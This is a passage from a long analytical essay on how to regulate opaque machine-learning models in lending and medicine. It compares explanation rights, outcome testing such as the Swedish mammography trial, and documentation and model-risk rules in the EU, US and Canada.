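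The regulator in the test was also unusually capable. It trained its own boosted trees on the same 518 variables and summarised the result to find the weights it wanted. An agency that can do this has most of what the lender has. The economists reply that their model also applies to a regulator that understands the data but can't see the lender's program because it is a trade secret. That fairly describes some agencies, but few would have 240,000 credit files to train on.

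Another limitation is that everyone in the main data had already obtained a card, so the approval gap covers only people whom some lender had approved. The data can't show how the models would have treated the people lenders turned away.

A second test, on recession risk, gave a less clear result. Blattner and colleagues took 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. In bad times, the complex model's error fell from 0.178 without a constraint to 0.156 with either summary, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. Targeting made little difference because both summaries picked out similar signs of past trouble. The researchers conclude that both sides prefer a constrained complex model to any simple one, but their results show both sides gaining only in comparison with the simple model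 that the regulator would choose. They assume that the lender puts 80% of its weight on good times, and on that weighting the lender does slightly better with its own simple model (an average error of 0.123) than with the targeted constraint (0.131).

Blattner and colleagues also consider punishing lenders for bad results. They point out that defaults take time to appear, and that a regulator who sees only results can't easily tell a reckless lender from an unlucky one. They would combine fines for bad results with checks on explanations before a model goes into use.

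### The European right to an explanation

In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer known in the judgment as CK because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and sent her a score indicating very good credit. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the decision because it thought the firm had done enough, so CK went back to court.

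The Viennese court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert said she would need close to full disclosure: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The firm would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

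The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of a firm's calculations doesn't excuse it from explaining them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment that had lost her the contract.

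The court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access to information whenever access would reveal a trade secret. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling binds other national courts that face the same issue, but the Viennese court had to settle CK's own case. Two weeks later the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to alert the trade body for financial service providers to the judgment.

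For most people, a statement such as "you would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two more years" is more useful than a formula, but the statement is much harder to check. The expert's list would have let CK, or someone helping her, recalculate the score and compare it with other people's. With a plain-language explanation, she has to trust the firm or persuade an authority to investigate.

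The GDPR right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. It may not cover a bank's loan decisions if loan officers use their own judgment and treat a score as one input among several.

### The AI Act's additional right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must provide these, even if a human made the final decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. It does not apply where another EU law already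 provides the same right.

It isn't clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those used for credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. The provisions it did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Article 86 is one of these. But the amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A rejected borrower could argue that the right exists because credit scoring is already on the list of high-risk uses. The lender could answer that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

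Many existing models will be exempt even after December 2027, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before then only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that is happy with its 800-tree model therefore has a reason to leave it as it is. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

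In 1976, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for denying credit. It hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that borrowers would learn how to improve their credit or correct mistakes.

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific principal reasons, and its official interpretations are strict about accuracy. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. It must disclose a factor even if the applicant will not see how it relates to credit; the interpretations give the age of a car as an example. If the true reason does not appear on the regulation's sample form, the lender can't tick the nearest one instead.

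These rules don't mention machine learning, and the agency in charge, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), has changed its position on how they apply to it. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) recounts that during the first Trump administration the bureau stressed the regulation's "built-in flexibility" and protected one company from enforcement while the company experimented with new kinds of data. Under President Biden, the bureau became stricter. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable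 models.

The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, including a 2023 circular on the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) explains that the bureau now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back its enforcement. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", and said that in the meantime it would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the old guidance.

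The withdrawal left in place the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretations, which contain the requirement that reasons be specific and accurate. In its notice, the CFPB said that its guidance had in many instances been inconsistent with the statutes, but it did not specifically object to the circular on complex algorithms. A borrower's lawyer can still argue that a lender whose model can't be explained is breaking the law, but can no longer cite the circular as current guidance. The main effect is that lenders have less reason to expect the federal regulator to act against them.

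### How a duty to give reasons affects the choice of model

None of these laws requires a lender to use a particular class of model. They can still rule out a model whose decisions the lender cannot explain, and they make some models cheaper to use than others.

Under Regulation B's official interpretations, one acceptable way to find the reasons for a refusal is to see where the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Any clerk could do this with a scoring table. The applicant who scored 50 on the earlier lender's table got 15 points for missed payments, 15 for debt, 5 for time in her job and 15 for credit history. If the averages are 24, 17, 13 and 17, she fell short by 9, 2, 8 and 2, so the letter should name missed payments and time in the job.

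The 800 trees do not assign points to each fact, so the lender has to produce them with a tool such as SHAP and defend the tool if someone challenges the letter. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* reports that different tools can give conflicting explanations of the same model, and that data scientists have no reliable way to choose between them. It also reports that some analysts think many post-hoc explanation methods can satisfy Regulation B. The paper suggests that the rules have nonetheless made lenders cautious, and may have led them to prefer more interpretable models for important decisions. This pressure is probably weaker since the bureau withdrew the circular, because the footnote on post-hoc methods was its clearest warning against relying on them.

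The European ruling seems to put less pressure on lenders to simplify their models. A lender can find out how different data would have changed a decision by rerunning the model with those data. This works as well for 800 trees as for a table, and the answer is exactly true of the model in either case. A lender that relied on such answers could meet the court's standard while keeping a complex model.

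The unconstrained lender in the credit-card test could also send every rejected applicant an accurate letter and still approve minority borrowers 4.5 percentage points less often. The two summaries narrowed this gap because the regulator chose the variables, set the weights and could refuse a model that did not match them. Neither the American duty to give reasons nor the two European rights give a regulator that power. A legislature persuaded by the economists' results would have to create it and give the regulator enough data to know which weights to require.

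## The case for judging models by their results

An output rule allows a model to be completely opaque, provided the regulator gets proof that it is safe and accurate in use. Most of the argument for this approach comes from medicine, where regulators already approve many products on that kind of evidence.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, urged the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to focus on how an AI system performs when its intended users operate it, and to give less weight to whether anyone can explain the system. They also called for well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View, which holds that a clinician may rely on a black box that has passed the usual tests for the safety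 and reliability of drugs and devices.

### Why explanations may be a poor bargain

Boris Babic, a philosopher and statistician, and Glenn Cohen, a law professor, later made a fuller case against post-hoc explanations in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They imagine a law school that admits people using only their admission-test score and undergraduate grade average. A linear model misclassifies 9 of 150 invented applicants and a small neural network misclassifies 6, so the school chooses the network. To give rejected applicants an explanation, the school fits a straight line to part of the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection.

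For applicants with middling scores, the line and the curve almost coincide. But at a test score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, while the network requires about 3.4. An applicant who relied on the explanation could raise her grade average to 3.1, reapply and still fail.

Tools such as LIME reduce this error by fitting a new line for each applicant. Babic and Cohen think this replaces one problem with another, because two rejected applicants who compare letters may find that the rule given to one would have admitted the other. They compare the tool to a court clerk explaining to a prisoner why the judge denied him parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner he was denied because he lacks one. This explanation fits the morning's cases, but the judge may not have considered diplomas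 at all.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a decision needs a legitimate justification, which does not have to be the reason that actually produced it. Appeal courts work roughly this way, since they review the reasons a trial judge wrote down. Babic and Cohen reply that courts tolerate this because people often can't know their own motives, whereas a developer can choose a model that lets anyone read the actual reasons for its decisions.

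Requiring explanations also has drawbacks. Babic and colleagues point out that if regulators approve only models that a tool can explain reasonably well, developers must avoid models that are hard to approximate, which may mean worse predictions in image recognition or genetics. Doctors may also become overconfident when a prediction comes with a simple explanation. The regulator would then give up some accuracy for an explanation that may be false, which both papers call "fool's gold".

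Babic and Cohen would rather have regulators choose openly between interpretability and accuracy. They would default to an interpretable model unless there is evidence that an opaque one suits the task better. They do not support a general ban on opaque models, because simple rules are hard to build from thousands of inputs, accuracy may suffer, and a ban could block useful methods before anyone knows which work best. But they do not conclude that only results matter, and for organ allocation and criminal justice they would consider requiring an interpretable model even if everyone agreed that it performed worse.

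The 2021 paper favours results more strongly when the task is diagnosis. Babic and colleagues give the example of a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat, where they think accuracy matters a lot and understanding matters less. Both papers reject the compromise in which a developer keeps the black box and attaches an explanation. Their objection is weaker against the targeted summaries that Blattner and colleagues tested, because a regulator uses those to constrain a model and does not present them as the reasons for its outputs.

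### The comparison with medicines

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, but it treats the comparison with medicines as the best objection to that view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium steadies people's moods. Many doctors don't know the details of the trials behind a drug either. Babic and colleagues observe that doctors trust the drug because the FDA approved it and other experts keep scrutinising it.

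A randomised trial can show that a treatment works without explaining how. It assigns patients at random, so the two groups should be alike in everything except the treatment, including things nobody thought to measure. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. A trial can test a neural network in the same way.

A regulator that treated models like medicines would, however, have to ask for far more evidence than the makers of many AI products already in use have had to provide. When Babic and colleagues wrote, most AI medical devices had reached the American market by a route that requires the maker to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of software that selects embryos for in vitro fertilisation from time-lapse video.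 Clinics introduced it without any randomised trial against human embryologists.

A model also differs from a pill in that it depends on each hospital's cameras, staff and record-keeping. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. One objection it quotes concerns a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. The model surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

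Blackman and Veerapen answer that failures like this come from the data and the testing. They seem right that an explanation doesn't protect against them, since a model can give a wrong answer with a sensible-looking explanation. They add that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data, much as she would check whether a drug trial included patients of the same age or ethnicity. She can do this only if the developer discloses who was in the data, so even a regulator who cares only about results needs some documentation.

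### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence of this kind for an AI system comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and also helped them detect cancers.

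The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors then diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting only the cancers found at screening could make a system look good even if it picked up many harmless growths and missed the dangerous ones.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
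|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The observed ratio was 1.55 / 1.76, or 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The system passed because the upper limit is below 1.20, but the interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference in the share of cancers found at screening is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* also reports, from earlier results, that radiologists had 44%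 less reading to do.

Based on these figures, screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next round, and others might never have caused harm. The second possibility is less of a worry because the improvement held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began. Still, the results don't establish how many lives earlier detection would save.

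Nobody could have learned any of this by reading the network's weights. The trial also tested the AI together with the radiologists, as *Ethics of AI in Medicine* recommends, because results depend on how people use a system as well as on the system itself. The evidence therefore justifies using the software only if at least one radiologist also reads every scan.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

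In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks did best. On one dataset, they had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

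They changed course because of a less accurate model trained on the same data, which produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that they usually sent those who had it straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often sought treatment sooner. They died less often than other patients because they got more care.

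A test on past records would miss the danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 11% of all patients die, but only 6% of those with asthma, because they receive intensive care. Without it, 25% of them would die. A model that gives asthma patients a 6% risk will look exactly right on the test records, because those patients also received intensive care. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the asthma patients will lose that care and 25% of them will die.

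Caruana (2022) notes that a model scores higher on the test data if it learns such patterns. He thinks the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which presumably wants to predict deaths under existing care, but that it needs to be corrected before doctors use it to choose treatment.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma column. But they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that error by changing one weight.

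Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patient records with a more flexible interpretable model. It adds a separate curve for each fact about the patient, and a few terms for pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can view each curve f as a graph and each pair as a coloured map. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma. An expert can set a misleading curve to zero or redraw it without changing the rest of the model. This model was at least as accurate as the opaque methods the researchers tried on the same records.

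The doctors drew on their own experience to explain why asthma patients survived, because the model did not show the reason. They could have missed a less familiar pattern among its 56 terms. But being able to read the model let them find a pattern to question, which they could not have done from an accuracy figure.

A defender of output rules can fairly reply that the researchers measured the wrong result. They tested how well the models predicted deaths under existing care, but the hospital needed to know which patients could safely stay at home. A randomised trial in which hospitals followed the model's advice would have measured that, and with enough asthma patients it would have exposed the error, but only by harming some of them. Running the model silently alongside the doctors would have been safer, but it would not have exposed the error, because the doctors would have kept sending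 asthma patients to intensive care. Inspecting an interpretable model can reveal dangers before patients are exposed to them, much as laboratory and animal tests do for medicines.

### Changed conditions, rare failures and contested decisions

Even a good trial measures a model's past performance, which may not hold if a hospital buys new scanners, doctors adopt a new treatment, or the developer updates the software. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* warns that randomised trials suit AI less well than drugs because AI changes so quickly. The Swedish trial had enrolled all its participants by the end of 2022, but its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026.

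Regulators could deal with much of this by approving a model for a stated use, requiring a fresh test after major updates, and comparing its predictions with outcomes at each site. Some problems, such as a jump in the number of photographs a model can't grade, would show up at once, while others, such as missed cancers, could take years. Monitoring can also mislead once people act on a model's predictions. If doctors save the patients the model flags as high-risk, its accurate warnings will look like false alarms. To avoid this, regulators would need records of the treatment each patient received, or a comparison group whose doctors don't see the predictions.

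Tests can miss rare failures when they include too few cases. If a model makes no serious mistakes in n independent test cases, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, so a result with no serious mistakes would have ruled out only rates above roughly 1 in 1,450. If only 30 of those patients had been pregnant, the true rate for pregnant patients could still have been as high as about 1 in 10, even if the model had made no serious mistakes among those 30.

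Developers can deliberately test on more people from small groups, and regulators can collect reports of harm after release, as they do for the side effects of medicines. Both methods work best for groups that somebody has thought to check. An interpretable model of tabular data helps with other groups because people can see every column, including ones that nobody suspected. A network that reads scans has no such columns to inspect, so wider testing may be the best protection available for that kind of model.

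Accuracy on average is not enough for people who want to contest a decision, because the model can still be wrong about them. Better testing can help them too. Babic and colleagues suggest letting people ask what a model would do with different or additional inputs. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner whose form contained a mistake, could have learned from one such rerun whether the mistake had changed his score, without needing to see the formula.

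Reruns are less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask about. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, and the effect of one fact may depend on all the others. Holm considers a black box that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The patient will want to know why this would be better than the alternatives, and her doctor can say only that the system is usually right. Holm concludes that validation is not enough where doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. A regulator could help by requiring the developer to report survival and side effects for each treatment in patients like her. That would give her much of what she needs to choose, even if the ranking remained unexplained.

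Testing helps least when people disagree about what the right result would be. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that uses predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. A trial could check the predictions, but it couldn't show whether the sickest patients or those likely to live longest should come first. For such decisions, they recommend using an interpretable model from the outset, even if it is less accurate, and fixing the procedure and reasons in advance.

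## The case for rules on how models are designed and documented

Babic and colleagues recommend deciding in advance on the reasons for allocating dialysis machines, which is a rule about how people build a system. Selbst and Barocas want such rules for machine learning generally. They argue that nobody can judge whether the rules a model follows are justified without knowing why its developers built it as they did. Most of that information is missing from the finished model, however readable it is.

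### Where intuition runs out

People who inspect a readable model usually judge it by intuition. The doctors in the pneumonia project distrusted the asthma rule as a guide to treatment because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Selbst and Barocas imagine a model that relied on skin cancer instead. Doctors would have no explanation for such a pattern, but it would be wrong to dismiss it as an accident of the data.

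People can also find an intuitive explanation too easily. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a network that distinguished images of wolves from images of huskies, and found that it relied mainly on snow in the background. The obvious explanation is that wolves tend to live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow, and they suspect they would have found the opposite explanation just as convincing.

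Some legal scholars would nevertheless make intuition the legal test. Pauline Kim, whose work Selbst and Barocas discuss, cites a finding that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. Kim would make it illegal to use such a pattern if nobody can explain it and its use puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Selbst and Barocas object that machine learning is valuable largely because it finds true patterns nobody would have guessed. Banning strange patterns could even preserve a disadvantage that using the unusual data would have reduced.

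They illustrate their alternative with an imagined lawsuit. A lender scores applicants partly on social-media data, journalists discover that it refuses black applicants more often, and some of those applicants sue. The lender must then show that it had a business need for the data. Its engineer is asked what social media has to do with repaying a loan and can only answer that "the data says so", at which point the lender loses under Kim's test.

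If the law required records, the engineer could say more. Her team's files might show that they tested the model with and without the social-media data, and that including the data narrowed the racial gap. Or they might show that more intuitive facts would have predicted repayment equally well but were very expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas think the first reason is worthwhile and that courts would have to weigh the second case by case. The files could also help the applicants, who may win by pointing to a less harmful model that the lender declined to use. Without records, applicants would have trouble learning what the alternatives were.

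### What the records should contain

Selbst and Barocas want developers to record the aims and constraints they started with, how these shaped the model, and how people use its output.

In lending, an early choice is what to predict. A lender that wants to avoid defaults will predict default, while one that wants profit may predict the profit from each applicant. This can decide a case. Suppose the applicant whose risk of default is 14% wants $10,000 for a year at 12% interest, and the lender would lose 60% of the money if she defaulted (again, the figures are illustrative). Before the lender's other costs, its expected gain is

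0.86 × $1,200 − 0.14 × $6,000 = $192

A lender that refuses everyone whose risk is above 10% turns her away, while one that cares only about profit accepts her and anyone else whose risk is below about 17%. Both could use the same 800 trees. At 30% interest, the break-even risk rises to 33%, so a predatory lender could use an accurate model to find people it can profitably overcharge. Selbst and Barocas point out that anyone can recognise this practice as predatory without looking at the model.

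The constraints developers face matter for a similar reason. A firm may lack skilled staff, or have competitors who would undercut a more careful and expensive process. Selbst and Barocas report that traditional credit scorers tend not to pay for the data they would need to make predictions about people on the margins of society. A regulator examining the finished model would see that those data were missing, but not whether the developers had rejected them as unreliable or found them too expensive.

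The record should also cover how people use the model, because its use can change after its developers have finished. Police in Chicago used a model to predict the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city had sought funding by promising to offer those people more social services, but in the end it only put them under surveillance. Similarly, the designers of COMPAS meant it to identify who would need social services after prison, but courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial. A model that is acceptable for offering help may be unacceptable for deciding detention, even if its weights stay the same.

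Selbst and Barocas describe several ways for outsiders to see these records. One is a public impact statement, modelled on those that American law has required for environmental decisions since 1970. Developers would publish a draft listing the options they chose and rejected, their reasons, and the likely effects of each option, including doing nothing. The public could comment before the final version. Companies would probably resist, because the statement could reveal their strategy even if the model stayed secret.

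Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. The organisation may keep the assessment to itself unless it indicates a high risk to people's rights, in which case the organisation must consult the data protection authority. Lawsuits can also force disclosure, since the parties can demand documents and question the engineers under oath.

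### Leaving technical choices to the developer

A legislature could go beyond requiring records and tell developers how to build their models. Lawyers call this regulation by design. Almada (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning by Design*, describes it as delegation, in which the law sets a requirement and the designers decide what it means in code. Governments delegate because they lack the expertise and because machine learning has too many uses for a regulator to study each one. Courts and regulators can still review what the designers decided.

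Design rules vary in how much freedom they leave. The GDPR requires organisations to build data protection principles into their systems, which leaves them to interpret the principles as well as choose the technology. The AI Act's duty to log events automatically is much narrower. Developers may choose how to produce the log, but compliance depends on whether the system records the required events.

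Almada thinks design rules can set quality standards, settle conflicts between values in advance, and make developers attend to things they would otherwise neglect. Documentation is one such thing, because the popular "agile" methods of writing software put continual revision ahead of thorough records. Interpretability can conflict with accuracy, and Almada suggests that a law could settle the conflict by requiring interpretable methods for tasks where simpler models give similar or "good enough" results. That would be looser than Rudin's condition of equal accuracy, since the legislature would have decided that some loss of accuracy was acceptable.

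But he thinks the scope for such rules is narrow. They work best when people accept the requirement as legitimate and when programmers can express it as "if this, then that" and change it later. The logging duty fits these conditions well, but an interpretability requirement fits them less well because nobody has an equally plain test of whether a model is interpretable enough.

Design rules are harder to apply when a company gets machine learning as a service from a large provider, as many do. The company can't change the underlying system, and the provider doesn't know enough about each use to deal with its risks. Almada warns that a design rule may therefore require something one of them can't do, or become too general to bind anyone.

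Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion based on how much models and their uses vary. Meta, for example, could use the same image classifier to help remove harmful posts or recommend posts that people might like, and these uses call for different safeguards. Models also change as developers update them and new data come in. To prescribe how to design and train each model, a regulator would need to know roughly as much as the companies do.

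Coglianese doesn't think output rules solve the problem either. They work where a regulator can specify and measure a result, perhaps because the model is part of a larger system that inspectors can test. The Swedish mammography trial was a test of that kind. In many other cases, he expects regulators to struggle to turn words such as "fair" and "explainable" into something measurable, and even for safety they must decide how safe is safe enough.

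He therefore favours management-based regulation, which regulators already use for food safety and the security of chemical plants. The company must look for risks in its own operations, write a plan for dealing with them, train its staff, monitor the results and keep records. Some versions also require an outside audit. The regulator doesn't have to know the right design in advance, because its job is to check that the company is looking for problems and fixing them.

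This is a strong argument against one technical rule for all machine learning, but a weaker one against a rule for a single use, such as deciding consumer loans from tabular data, where the inputs and harms are fairly well known. Coglianese himself wants specialised agencies to regulate machine learning in their own fields, though he believes even they will face too much variety for detailed rules. An agency that had collected enough comparisons between scoring tables and boosted trees might reasonably disagree about its own sector.

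### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed and developed so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that describe the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. These requirements are meant to help organisations such as banks and hospitals understand the systems they use, whereas the explanation rights discussed earlier belong to the person affected.

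The requirement that users be able to interpret a model's output doesn't forbid any class of model or explicitly favor simpler ones. How much it demands depends on what "interpret" means. A loan officer who sees a predicted risk of 14% might need to know only that about 14 in 100 such applicants default, how accurate the model is, and for whom it is unreliable. A good manual could provide that even for a model made of 800 decision trees. If the officer must also know why this applicant scored 14%, the lender needs either a post-hoc explanation or a simpler model.

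In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and think the resulting legal risk will deter investment. They propose separate definitions and measurable standards written by industry. In the meantime, a developer can't be sure how much transparency is enough.

The duty will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the industry federation Leaseurope. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that legislators postponed the duty so that the standards clarifying the rules would be in place first. Those standards may affect the choice of model more than the article itself does.

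### The American guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with the two other main federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks since 2011, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

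SR 26-2 does not strictly require a developer to do anything. It "does not set forth enforceable standards", and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor handling of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

The practices they recommend resemble those Coglianese describes. Developers start with a clear statement of the model's purpose, test the model, and involve the people who will use it. Independent experts then challenge the work, and they have enough standing in the bank to force changes. Checking whether a model is conceptually sound involves "assessing and documenting model design", including the main modelling choices, the assumptions and the selection of data.

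The guidance doesn't rule out any class of model within its scope, but it gives banks a mild reason to prefer simple ones, because the agencies count complexity as a source of risk and suggest more rigorous testing for complex models. They don't insist on interpretability. When evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical, they suggest either interpretability measures or a comparison with other models, so a bank could compare its boosted trees with a scoring table and leave the trees unexplained.

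The documentation section in SR 11-7's successor is only two sentences long. It mentions continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and help with repairs. Selbst and Barocas had already found that SR 11-7 treated documentation mainly as a matter of validation, and its successor does little to meet their demand that documentation give the reasons for a model's design. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's detailed handbook on the subject and 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

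SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion covers some of the most opaque models that banks use. A commentator in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that it leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves.

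The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in autumn 2026 with a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems. Documentation is one of its 16 components. The framework suggests that banks may classify risk by the possible consequences, the system's freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach seems sensible, but it removes the mild preference for simplicity in SR 26-2.

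### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) asks for a fuller justification in its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. It replaces a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Client Advisory*).

The person or unit responsible for a model "should establish a clear rationale" for using it, including its purpose and the risks of the intended use. For AI, the rationale should cover how much explainability the use requires and whether the institution needs other controls, "especially for 'black box approaches'". Developers should document their data, assumptions, methods, tests and any use of expert judgement, as well as the model's limitations. A reviewer independent of the developers then checks whether the model is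 sound and explainable enough for its purpose.

Complexity can raise a model's risk rating, which brings closer review, more documentation and approval at a higher level. Depending on the rating and the review, the institution may have to restrict the model's use or try "a different modeling approach". But it may approve a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them, or if the people responsible justify using it.

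OSFI does not ban any class of model. It told institutions in the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23* that its principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling". But when institutions asked what to do about vendors who won't share enough documentation, OSFI declined to make allowances. A bank therefore has more reason to avoid a product whose maker keeps it secret than one that is merely complicated.

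The practical differences are easier to see for the lender with 800 trees, supposing that it operated under each rule in turn:

| Rule | What the lender must do to keep its trees | What it might save by switching to a scoring table |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Make the scores interpretable to its loan officers and provide instructions that state the model's limits | A post-hoc explanation tool, if officers must know the reasons for each score |
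| SR 26-2 | Nothing enforceable, though good practice is to document the main choices and test the model | Some of the testing |
| Guideline E-23 | Justify the choice, decide how much explainability the use requires, and pass an independent review | Some review and documentation, if the table earns a lower risk rating |

(For simplicity, the first row assumes that the lender built the model itself.)

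### Complete files and opaque models

The main objection to all these rules is that a developer can complete every document and still have a model that nobody understands. Someone could read our lender's entire file and still not know how a particular applicant's score would change if she had been in her job five months longer. The file therefore can't replace a readable model for an applicant who needs to check how her own score was calculated.

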